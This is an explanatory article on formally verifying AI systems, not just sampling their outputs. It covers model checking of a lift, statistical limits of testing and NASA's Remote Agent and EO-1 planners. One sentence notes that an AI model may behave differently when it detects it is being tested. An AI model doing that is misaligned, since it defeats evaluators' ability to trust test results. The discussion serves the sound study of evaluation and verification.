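# Verifying every behaviour an AI system permits, not a sample of its outputs

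## What it means to check every permitted behaviour

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precise requirement in every situation its description allows. Engineers use it on computer chips, communication protocols and device drivers. Since the late 1990s, researchers have also used it on AI systems, including spacecraft controllers, neural networks and language models.

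Testing is the more common way to gain confidence in a system. If n test runs go well, the tester can say that no failure occurred in those n runs. Verification aims to show that no permitted run fails. A system can pass all its tests and still fail seriously in a run that nobody tested. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, Pecheur recounts that a year of testing missed a deadlock that stopped the AI controller of the Deep Space 1 probe within hours of its taking command in 1999.

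### Searching a small system by hand

Take a lift that serves two floors. Three facts describe it at any moment: which floor it is at (or has just left), whether its door is open, and whether its motor is on. Each combination is a state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The lift starts at the ground floor with the door closed and the motor off. Four kinds of step can then change its state:

- A closed door can open if the motor is off.
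- An open door can close.
- The motor can start if the door is closed.
- A moving lift can arrive at the other floor, where the motor stops.

A transition system consists of a set of states, one or more of which are initial, and the allowed steps between them. A behaviour of the lift is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows allowed steps, and the lift's behaviour space is the set of all such sequences. This set is infinite because the lift can run forever and can either open its door or leave at every stop.

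A specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For the lift, the specification is that the motor is never on while the door is open. Two of the eight states break this rule, one at each floor, so the lift meets its specification only if no behaviour can reach either of them. We can check this by listing the initial state, adding every state one step away, and repeating this for each new state until there are no more to add.

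| State | Floor | Door | Motor | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ground | closed | off | 2 (door opens), 3 (motor starts) |
| 2 | ground | open | off | 1 (door closes) |
| 3 | ground | closed | on | 4 (lift arrives) |
| 4 | upper | closed | off | 5 (door opens), 6 (motor starts) |
| 5 | upper | open | off | 4 (door closes) |
| 6 | upper | closed | on | 1 (lift arrives) |

The search ends having found all six reachable states, and neither forbidden state is among them. Every behaviour, however long, is a walk among these six states, so the finite search is enough to show that none of the infinitely many behaviours reaches a forbidden state.

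Suppose a programmer forgets the condition on the motor, so that a closed door can open at any time. The lift can then go in one step from state 3 to moving with its door open. The path from state 1 through state 3 to that state is a counterexample, a concrete behaviour that violates the specification. An engineer can replay it to see which condition is missing. Ten thousand test trips would miss the fault if no passenger pressed the button between floors.

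Model checking automates this search. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson developed it in the United States in the early 1980s, and Joseph Sifakis did so independently in France. The three describe it in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, where Clarke remarks that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

### "Always" and "eventually"

For a machine to check a specification, it must be written in a formal language, usually temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. "Always P" is true of a behaviour if P holds in every one of its states, and "eventually P" is true if P holds in at least one. The lift's rule becomes "always not (motor on and door open)". Operators can also be nested, as in "always, if someone calls the lift, then eventually it comes", or "always eventually P", which means that P recurs without end.

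The rule about the door is a safety property, which specifies that some bad event never happens. The promise that the lift comes is a liveness property, which specifies that something good eventually happens. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms for programs in 1977, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. In his later course notes, *Liveness*, he distinguishes them by how much of a run one needs to see to show a violation. A finite portion is enough for a safety property, but a liveness property may require looking at the whole of an endless run.

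Safety alone is easy to satisfy, since a lift that never moves obeys the door rule. But liveness needs extra assumptions. "Eventually the lift reaches the upper floor" is false of the lift above, because the door can open and close forever (states 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on). To exclude that loop, an engineer has to assume fairness, which means that any step that becomes possible again and again must eventually happen. A weaker assumption that covers only steps that stay possible without interruption would not exclude the loop, because the motor cannot start while the door is open. Adding a deadline, as in "The lift comes within a minute", makes the property a safety property again, since one minute of recording can show the breach.

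### State explosion

The hand search worked because the lift has only six states. Each added two-valued variable doubles the number of possible states, so 50 of them give 2^50, or about 10^15. A computer examining a million states a second would take more than 35 years to check them all. The state counts of parts that run side by side also multiply, so ten such lifts in one building have 6^10 joint states, about 60 million. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and Clarke and colleagues call it the major problem in model checking. They add that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture of complexity theory.

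Many real systems are far from the worst case, though. Checkers that list states one at a time may handle about a million. Symbolic model checking represents a set of states by a logical condition they share. For example, "motor off" covers half the lift's states. It then computes the successors of the whole set in one operation. This method made it possible to check systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements passed 10^120. Another technique skips redundant orderings. If two lifts move independently, the checker needs to explore only one order of their steps.

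Bounded model checking trades some coverage for speed by looking only for counterexamples up to a chosen length. In one circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory cells), such a search found a fault 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. If the search finds nothing, there could still be a fault beyond the bound, unless the bound is large enough to reach every state. Three steps are enough for the lift, but for a large circuit it is hard to work out how many steps are enough.

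### Over-approximation, soundness and completeness

One can also search an over-approximation, a simpler system whose behaviours include every real one and perhaps some that never occur. If none of these behaviours violates the specification, no real behaviour does either. For example, if the lift model omits the floor number, only three reachable states remain: closed and still, open and still, and closed and moving. None breaks the rule, so the full model is safe too. This reasoning works only if every step of the real system has a counterpart in the simpler one and the simplification keeps the facts that the specification mentions.

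Leaving details out of a model can cause false alarms. Suppose a second lift has a lock that holds the door shut during travel, and an engineer omits the lock to make the model smaller. The door in this model can open at any time, so the search reports that the lift can move with its door open, which the real lift never does. The engineer finds the mistake by replaying the counterexample on the full system, then puts the lock back and searches again. Some model checkers run this loop automatically.

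A tool may also over-approximate numbers by replacing a set of values with the interval from the smallest to the largest. A voltage that is always either 0 or 10 then becomes "between 0 and 10", and if the specification forbids 5, the tool raises an alarm about a value that never occurs. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, draws each possible execution of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. Testing follows only some of the curves and may miss one that enters the zone. An over-approximation encloses all the curves in a region. If that region doesn't overlap the zone, the program is safe. If it does, a real execution may or may not enter the zone.

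A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles. Exhaustive search of the lift is both. A verifier that computes one over-approximation and stops is sound but incomplete, because a result of "not proved" can arise either from a faulty system or only from a coarse approximation. Cousot points out that no automatic method can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs, since no algorithm can correctly answer every question about all their executions.

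### What a clean test record supports

Statistical testing is an alternative to proof that needs no model of the system and no access to its internals. Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If all n tests do pass, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. At the same confidence level, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and putting it below one in a million takes about three million tests.

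Testing a sample of outputs works well for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask a language model for harmful output. A clean result, with no harmful output on any prompt, multiplies the odds in favour of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3. Better tests can reduce the number needed. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, that gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts give when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

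Very low failure rates usually take too long to confirm by testing. Aircraft control software, for example, may need a failure probability of at most 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected wait for a single failure at that rate is more than a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They allow an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 16 months.

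All these figures assume that testers draw their tests from the conditions in which people will use the system. An adversary breaks that assumption. If one input in 10^12 causes a failure, random tests will almost never hit it, and the 3/n bound holds for random use, but someone who has found the input can send it every time. A condition that is common in use but absent from the test site can cause the same problem without an adversary. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

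The problem grows with agents, systems in which a language model chooses tool calls or other actions over several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with four milestones. The auditors start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it never gets past any of them. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this result keeps the chance of it completing the whole task under 1% for up to 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts. Both numbers depend on the agent being no more likely to succeed in deployment, whatever has happened before, than from the auditors' prepared starting points, and the audit does not test that.

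Evaluators of agents mostly report average success over sampled tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured 15 models in more detail and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They leave safety violations out of their overall score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They do not cover adversarial attacks.

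### "Never" and "with probability at most p"

The faulty lift shows the difference between these two statements. Suppose a passenger presses the button between floors on one trip in a million. Then "the door opens during travel with probability at most one in a million per trip" is true, but "the door never opens during travel" is false. Over a million independent trips, the door has about a 63% chance of opening during travel at least once.

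To prove that a system never does something, one needs to know which behaviours are possible, but not how often they occur. Stating a probability also requires a distribution over inputs or over the system's own random choices. Butler and Finelli observe that software is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that its errors look random because its inputs arrive at random. Some systems, however, make random choices themselves. If such a system gives every output a nonzero probability, no output can be ruled out entirely, and the most one can prove is a bound on the probability of the forbidden ones. One can prove such a bound by calculating the total probability of all the bad behaviours rather than estimating it from samples.

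### What the proof is about

A proof can be about one of three things. The easiest is a model of the system, like the table of lift states. Pecheur warns that any such result depends on the model reflecting the design, and that a property proved for four components may fail for five. The risk of a mismatch between model and design is smaller for digital hardware, because engineers can generate exact models from its design files. Clarke and colleagues say this probably explains why model checking succeeded there first. To model software, engineers have to define what the programming language means and then omit some details.

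A proof about the deployed system has to cover the code that runs, including its arithmetic and timing. Such a proof rules out the possibility that the programmer built something different from the model, but it does not rule out a faulty sensor. If a lift's door sensor jams and reports "closed" while the door is open, the code follows its rule correctly and the lift moves with its door open.

To exclude that outcome, engineers have to prove something about the system together with its environment, which for the lift means sensors, cables, power supply and passengers. Nobody has a complete transition system for those, so engineers write down assumptions about them, for instance that the sensor reports correctly within a tenth of a second, and prove that the lift is safe as long as the assumptions hold. They then have to check the assumptions by measurement and testing.

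## Deep Space 1: model checking an onboard AI controller

In May 1999 the Remote Agent became the first AI software to control a working spacecraft, Deep Space 1, which NASA had launched the previous October to try out new technology. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the Remote Agent so that mission controllers could send goals instead of long lists of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of photographing certain asteroids during the next week and running the engine 90% of the time.

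Three programs did most of the work:

- The planner turned the goals into a schedule of activities.
- The executive carried out the schedule. It ran many tasks at the same time and sent commands to the rest of the flight software.
- Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to diagnose faults and suggest repairs.

If the executive could not recover from a fault, it put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan.

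The planner was a general search program that worked from a domain model, which described the available actions, their preconditions and their effects. One rule in the Deep Space 1 model required the camera to point at an asteroid while photographing it. The planner built a schedule piece by piece and backtracked when it met a conflict. It sent the finished plan straight to the executive, so nobody on the ground could catch a bad plan first.

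### Testing the planner

A planner can fail by producing a plan that breaks a spacecraft requirement, or by finding no plan within the time allowed. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) write that they would ideally have proved that every plan the domain model permits meets the requirements. They thought this might be possible for some requirements but was almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm could settle every case, so they tested the planner instead.

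The planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs. To choose test inputs, the testers described each input by 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the camera's state and the time needed for a turn. Several parameters had a huge or infinite range, so a test engineer who knew the domain model picked a few values of each, largely by intuition. Testing every combination of those values would still have taken tens of billions of tests.

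A bug that depends on only one or two parameters will show up in far fewer tests, as long as every pair of values occurs together in at least one of them. Suppose the camera is off or ready, the camera is healthy or faulty, and the thrust is low or high. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Camera switch | Camera health | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | healthy | low |
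| 2 | off | faulty | high |
| 3 | ready | healthy | high |
| 4 | ready | faulty | low |

The number of tests in such an "all-pairs" set grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred tests can cover a system with 80 or more parameters. The Remote Agent's testers generated 126 tests.

A failed all-pairs test is hard to diagnose because it differs from a normal run in several values at once. The testers therefore added 119 "all-values" tests. Each one changed a single parameter of a baseline input known to give a valid plan, so a failure pointed to that change. The full suite of 289 cases also included 22 tests of the planner's interfaces.

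One round of testing took about six work-weeks, but running the cases took only about half a day. People spent the rest updating the tests after software changes, working out why cases had failed, and filing and closing bug reports.

The tests found many bugs, and the planner made no errors in flight. But Smith and colleagues write that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". For an ordinary program, engineers can measure how much of the code a test suite runs. The testers knew of no such measure for a planner's domain model and could not know how many bugs remained.

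Some of the gaps became apparent before the flight. One bug depended on three quantities together: how long the ion engine took to start, how long remained until the next session of navigation photographs, and how long the probe took to turn to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing can miss such a bug, just as the four tests above never combine high thrust with a camera that is healthy but off. Engineers found this bug by luck while integrating the software. The testers had also assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that some real turns took over an hour. In March 1999 the mission's managers set new limits on the use of the engine and camera, and the team compressed its six-day scenario into two days. The tighter schedule forced the planner to backtrack more, and it sometimes ran out of time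 before finding a plan.

It was too late to redesign the whole suite, so the team concentrated on whether the planner could produce a new plan whenever a fault might require one. There were 172,800 possible start times, one for each second of the two days. The engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 times when the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of all start times. The accuracy of that figure depends on the list of 25 times, which the engineers drew up by hand.

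### Modelling the executive

The executive was also hard to test because its tasks ran concurrently, with a scheduler switching between them. Pecheur points out that such a program can react differently to the same inputs depending on when the switches happen, so it may pass a test once and fail the same test later. A model checker controls the switching in its model and can try every order.

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a group at Ames used the model checker SPIN on the core of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how this core kept tasks from interfering with each other. One task might need the camera on while another tried to turn it off. Before a task could bring about a condition such as "camera on", it had to lock that condition in a table. The executive also kept a database of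 what was currently true on board. If the camera went off while a task had it locked on, the table and the database no longer matched. A background task called the daemon looked for such mismatches and interrupted the tasks they affected. When it had nothing to do, it slept until the table or the database changed.

The group turned about 3,000 lines of the executive's code, written in the language LISP, into a 500-line model that SPIN could read. They kept the operations on the lock table and dropped most other details. They also limited the number of tasks and conditions to keep the search small. They then wrote two specifications:

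- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- Whenever a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

The rule about releasing locks is a safety property, and the rule about failed conditions is a liveness property.

SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states per model, in 0.5 to 20 seconds. Both specifications were false. The group found five errors: one broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about failed conditions, and one merely made some code run twice. The locking error was easy to overlook. The programmers had made sure that a task would release its locks if the daemon interrupted it, but they had not protected the releasing code itself. If the daemon interrupted that code, the task ended with its lock still in place.

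### How the daemon missed an event

One of the other errors concerned the way the daemon went to sleep. Every change to the table or the database sent out a signal, called an event, and added one to a counter. After each round of checks, the daemon compared the counters with their values at the start of the round. If they had gone up, something had changed in the meantime and the daemon did another round. Otherwise it slept until the next event. SPIN produced this counterexample:

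1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no disagreement.
2. It checks the counters. They have not changed, so its next instruction is to sleep.
3. Before the daemon carries out that instruction, a locked condition fails. The database changes, the counter goes up and the signal goes out.
4. The daemon goes to sleep.

The signal had no effect because the daemon was still awake, and the counter went up too late for the daemon's check. Unless another event occurs, the daemon never wakes, and the affected tasks continue without the condition they need. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two things happens first. The group suggested putting the check and the sleep instruction inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

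A test would reveal the fault only if a condition happened to fail in the brief gap between the check and the sleep. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors without model checking. Most of the work was building the model, which took about 12 person-weeks, while the verification took about one week.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took command at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17, 1999. It made its first plan, responded to a simulated camera fault, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off as expected. Its executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. The team collected what information it could and ended the run. By late afternoon it had found the cause, a missing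 critical section in the executive.

The faulty code had the same form as the daemon's but was in a different module. It involved two tasks, A and B. Task A checked a counter and, if the counter had not changed, slept until B sent an event. A then sent an event back to B. In flight, B's event arrived just after A had checked the counter and before A went to sleep. A therefore slept waiting for an event that had already arrived, while B waited for an event that only A could send. Neither could continue, a situation called deadlock.

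More than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed had missed the error. Nicola Muscettola, one of the Remote Agent's developers, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. If those runs had been random samples of flight conditions, the 3/n bound would have put the failure rate below about one in a thousand runs. But the order in which tasks run depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, and Havelund and colleagues say the testers had not anticipated the conditions that arose in flight.

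Engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent ran for six more hours with the error still in its code and completed its remaining objectives.

The 1997 analysis could not have caught this error, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they had set out to evaluate model checking. They had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

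On the same Friday, the Ames group got access to the executive's source code and set out to find the error over the weekend, without contact with the people who already knew the answer. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another team modelled the suspicious part in Java, and a translator called Java PathFinder converted the model for SPIN. By Sunday SPIN had reported the deadlock. The group already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and people on both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. They used the model checker to confirm a suspicion they had formed by reading the code.

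### What the models left out

SPIN searched the models exhaustively, but the group had simplified the executive by judgement, without proving that the simplifications preserved its errors. Every error they found in the 1997 model was also in the LISP code, so the counterexamples were real. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that a search that found nothing would have been weaker evidence, because they might have removed an error while simplifying.

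The weekend model shows how this could happen. The event counter in the real program can grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the group made the model's counter return to 0 after 2. If three events arrive between two checks, this counter is back at its old value and the task goes to sleep, whereas the real task would keep running. The model therefore includes a behaviour the program lacks and omits one the program has. Because it is not an over-approximation, a proof that the model is safe would not show that the program is safe.

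The group later built a tool to automate this kind of simplification. It replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as "the task's recorded count equals the current count". After each step, the tool used a theorem prover to work out which facts must now be true or false. When it could not determine whether a fact was true, it allowed both possibilities. The resulting model covers every real behaviour of the Java code, although checking it may produce false alarms. The method still relied on people translating the LISP code into Java correctly.

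Even an exact model of the executive would have left out the software around it. During Friday's run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, which then had the engine's state wrong, though this did no harm. The team had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and had decided that fixing this was outside the scope of the experiment. Checking a model in which every message arrives could not have found this failure.

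### Checking the planner's domain model

After the flight, Bernard and colleagues recommended using formal methods on the Remote Agent's general-purpose engines. Missions could share the cost because later spacecraft would reuse the same engines. Domain models, however, change with every spacecraft. About 45% of the planner's 233 problem reports concerned its domain model, while fewer than 10% concerned its search engine.

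Researchers at Ames had started to model-check domain models before the flight. In work published in 1998, they translated a small sample by hand and compared three model checkers on it. Pecheur reports that SMV, a symbolic model checker, took about 0.05 seconds, against about 30 seconds for the slower tools. However, the translation left out time, and the planner's real models contain many durations and deadlines.

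Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund included them in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL* by translating domain models into timed automata. A timed automaton is a transition system with clocks, whose steps may depend on the clock readings. A clock can show infinitely many values, so a model checker can't list them one by one. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, handles ranges of values together by storing inequalities between clocks.

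Their example is a rover that collects a rock. The rover can be at its spacecraft, travelling to the rock, picking it up or travelling back. The rock is either at its original location or with the rover. The domain model limits how long most of the rover's activities can take:

| Rover's activity | Allowed duration | Earliest end | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting at the spacecraft | 0 to 10 | 0 | 10 |
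| travelling to the rock | 5 to 20 | 5 | 30 |
| picking up the rock | 3 to 9 | 8 | 39 |

Adding up the shortest and longest durations shows that the rover has the rock after 8 to 39 time units.

In the translation, the rover and the rock each become an automaton with its own clock. The rover's clock restarts whenever the rover changes activity. The rover must finish picking up the rock when this clock is between 3 and 9. The domain model requires the rock to be with the rover from the instant the pick-up ends, so the translation makes these two changes a single step that both automata must take together.

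Khatib and colleagues then used UPPAAL to check whether any run leads to the rock being with the rover. UPPAAL found one in which the rover waits, travels to the rock, picks it up and starts back. This is the same plan that the planner found. To show that no plan does something forbidden, one can check that no run reaches the forbidden state. For instance, UPPAAL can check whether two conditions that should exclude each other ever hold at once. If they do, the domain model is probably missing a constraint. If some state is unreachable, the model's constraints may contradict each other.

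These answers are only as reliable as the translation. Khatib and colleagues present their translation as an algorithm with a worked example. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove the correctness of a program that encodes planning problems as timed automata. When the model checker reports that no plan can reach the goal, another verified program checks its evidence.

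The rover example has only six states for its two objects, but the Deep Space 1 model had to cover power, thrust, camera use and the probe's orientation. The planner's output also depended on more than the domain model, because during its search it queried the navigation and attitude-control software, for instance for the duration of a turn. Pecheur wrote in 2000 that model checkers for real-time systems did not yet scale to models of realistic size. Khatib and colleagues found that their algorithm worked well on models of limited size and complexity, but that complete planning models were "much too complex for a complete translation", so they planned to build simplified models instead.

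## Earth Observer 1: searching all the plans a planner's model allows

After Deep Space 1, NASA put a planner on board a second spacecraft, Earth Observer 1 (EO-1), a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Its software compared new images with older ones. When it detected a flood or a fire, it set a goal of taking a more detailed picture, and a planner called ASPEN worked out the necessary activities. Engineers at JPL had intended a six-month demonstration, but the software ran the mission from 2004 to 2017 (Chien 2022, *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*).

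Like the Remote Agent's planner, ASPEN combines a general search program with a domain model written for one spacecraft. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) observe in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that most errors in such systems are in the domain models.

Engineers can check the domain model without verifying the search program. A planner that respects the model always returns a plan the model allows, and its search strategy determines which one. If every allowed plan is safe, then any planner that respects the model is safe, however it searches. The set of allowed plans over-approximates what the planner will actually produce. This argument assumes that the model describes the spacecraft correctly and that the planner respects the model.

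ASPEN looks for one good plan and skips most of the alternatives, so running it reveals only a few of the allowed plans, and it may find none even when one exists. Engineers usually generated about 100 plans and read through them. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) proposed instead giving the domain model to SPIN, the model checker that had found the errors in the Remote Agent's executive. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues, 2008) presented a program that translates ASPEN's models into SPIN's language, and used it on the EO-1 model.

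### Turning activities into processes

An ASPEN model lists activities and the resources and conditions they depend on. The translator turns each activity into a process, a small program that runs alongside the others. Each process has two steps, the start and the end of the activity, and each step has a guard, a condition that must be true before the step can happen. The start step waits until the resources are available, then takes them. The end step waits for any activity that must finish first, then releases the borrowed resources and records the activity's results.

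SPIN tries every order of steps that the guards allow. Each order that reaches the goal is a plan. SPIN tracks only the order, so activities have a start and an end but no duration.

Havelund and colleagues illustrate the method with a rover that drills a hole, stores the results in a data buffer and transmits them to a spacecraft. Its battery starts with 75 units of power, holds at most 100 and must never fall below 10. These limits and the model's other rules give the following guards:

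| Activity | Can start when | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| drill | buffer is free and empty, power is at least 80 | uses 70 units, leaves the buffer full |
| transmit | buffer is free, power is at least 40 | uses 30 units |
| charge | power is at most 75 | adds 25 units |

An experiment includes each activity once, and the charging must end before the drilling does.

Model checkers look for violations, so to get a plan from SPIN, one has it check the claim that no plan exists. Here the team used the claim that the rover never finishes transmitting. SPIN returned a counterexample in which the rover transmits before it has drilled anything. The mistake, shown in the table, is that the model lets the rover transmit without any data in the buffer. The team changed the model so that transmitting requires a full buffer and empties it.

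SPIN then found no counterexample, which meant the rover could no longer transmit. With 75 units of power it cannot drill, so it has to charge first, which brings it to 100. Drilling leaves 30 units, and transmitting needs 40. The team raised the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110. SPIN then found a plan in which the rover drills, charges and transmits, ending with 10 units.

Finally, the team searched for a plan in which the rover transmits without having drilled and, as they had hoped, found none. But the rover would also have passed this check before they fixed the power supply, when it could not transmit at all, just as a lift that never moves obeys the door rule.

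### The Earth Observer 1 search

The EO-1 model had more than 100 activities and about 7,300 lines, which the translator turned into about 4,000 lines for SPIN. The satellite had two imaging instruments that shared a solid-state recorder. The model's designers were concerned that a plan might read from the recorder and write to it at the same time, so the team specified that reading and writing never overlap. SPIN found no violation in either of two experiments:

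| States explored | Time on one processor | Time on eight processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Neither search was exhaustive, because both used a memory-saving technique called bit-state hashing. A model checker has to record which states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them again. If each state takes 100 bytes, for example, 2.5 billion states take 250 gigabytes. Bit-state hashing replaces the stored states with a long row of bits, all initially set to 0. When the checker reaches a state, it calculates a position in the row from the state's contents. (Real checkers often use several positions per state.) If the bit there is 0, the checker sets it to 1 and explores the state. If the bit is already 1, the checker treats the state as visited and moves on.

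But two different states can have the same position. The checker then skips the one it reaches second, along with any states it could reach only from there. In the faulty lift described earlier, the door can open during travel. The lift starts in state 1, at the ground floor with its door closed, and enters state 3 when the motor starts. If states 1 and 3 have the same position, the search visits states 1 and 2, skips state 3 and ends without finding the fault.

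Any violation the search finds is a real violation in the translated model, but finding none does not rule out violations in the skipped states. Havelund and colleagues describe their method as verifying the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability". The number of states visited does not establish such a probability without an estimate of how many the search missed, so the EO-1 result is evidence from a very large test rather than a proof.

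The translation also dropped the model's times and durations, real numbers, priorities, and one of the ways activities pass values to each other. Engineers had to rewrite by hand any C++ functions the model used, such as the one that calculates the power needed to drill to a given depth.

Leaving out durations does little harm when the property is about order, because it only removes constraints and the worst result is a false alarm. But some hazards depend on time. EO-1's engineers identified one, an instrument overheating because it stays on too long, and SPIN cannot check for it in a model without durations. The other omissions can remove real behaviours. For example, if an activity cannot pass a value back, the search will miss any plan that depends on that value.

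The mission relied mainly on testing to gain confidence in the software before it flew. In the 2005 workshop volume, Cichy, Chien and colleagues calculate that trying just a normal and a failure value for every parameter would take 2^36 tests, or more than 68 billion, at a few hours each. They instead varied the parameters around a standard scenario, and simulated more than six years of operations in six months. They also built a separate safety monitor that read the commands sent to the simulated spacecraft and reported any that broke a safety rule. Its developers did not know the domain model, so the monitor could reveal mistakes in the model as well as in the planner.

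### Counterexamples no planner would choose

A model checker that ignores the planner's goal may report sequences of actions that the planner would never choose. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, give the example of a microwave oven whose door is open. Starting the oven in this state causes an error, so a model checker searching for errors returns the one-step sequence "start oven". But the planner's goal is to heat food, and starting the oven with its door open does not achieve that, so the planner closes the door first. Shrinah and Eder call a sequence like "start oven" an invalid planning counterexample.

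Shrinah and Eder point to a similar case in the 2005 work by Smith and colleagues. The planner had to schedule five activities that produce data, using a buffer with room for four blocks and two activities that free up space. SPIN reported a sequence that ran both space-freeing activities first, while the buffer was still empty, and so got stuck after four blocks. They argue that no sound planner would return this sequence, because it does not achieve the goal. Such false alarms can do harm if engineers respond by restricting the model in ways that block useful plans.

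Their solution is to include the goal in the specification. Let p be the safety property, g the goal, and F the operator "eventually". The model checker then has to verify

¬(F¬p ∧ Fg)

This means that p holds throughout every run that reaches the goal g, so a counterexample now has to both violate p and reach g. It could still violate p only after reaching g, when a planner would already have stopped. To exclude such runs, Shrinah and Eder add "the goal has not been reached" to the guard of every step, so that no step can follow the goal.

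They try this on a model of a diver who has to photograph a place in a cave and return to the surface. Each swim and each photograph uses up one tank of oxygen. The safety property is that the diver is never inside the cave, away from the entrance, without a full tank within reach. The results depend on what the search includes:

- With only the safety property, the diver swims in with one tank and cannot get out.
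- With the goal added, the diver takes four tanks, completes the task with three of them, then swims back in with the last one and cannot get out.
- With the goal and the extra guard, an exhaustive search by SPIN finds no counterexample.

The last result holds for one goal and one initial state. Model checkers always need an initial state, but Shrinah and Eder's method also fixes the goal. A search that ignores the goal can give a stronger result, because if no sequence of actions violates p, no plan for any goal does. Their method therefore helps most when the broader search finds a violation. EO-1's software generated new goals in flight, so engineers would have to repeat the check for each possible goal and initial state. Shrinah and Eder expect this to be practical in applications with few goals.

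The method also covers only planners that never add needless steps. Without this guarantee, even a sound planner can return a plan that takes an unsafe detour and still reaches its goal.

### Later work on plans and models

Shrinah and Eder also ran their check with a planner instead of SPIN. They asked it for a plan that reaches the goal and violates the safety property, and it found none. A bug in the planner could make such an answer wrong. Wang and Abdulaziz's tool reduces this risk because a verified program checks its answers. To use it for safety, one makes the forbidden condition the goal and asks for a certificate that no plan reaches it. The tool also handles durations, which the EO-1 translation left out.

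Wang and Abdulaziz tried the tool on 397 benchmark problems, allowing 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory for each. It proved 75 of them unsolvable, ran out of time on 176 and ran out of memory on 135. The best unverified tool they tested proved 146 unsolvable. Wang and Abdulaziz's certificates still depend on some unverified software, including the program that reads the problem and the one that fills in its objects. Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines of code and proof that extend the work to numerical quantities, and Isabelle/HOL checked the proofs.

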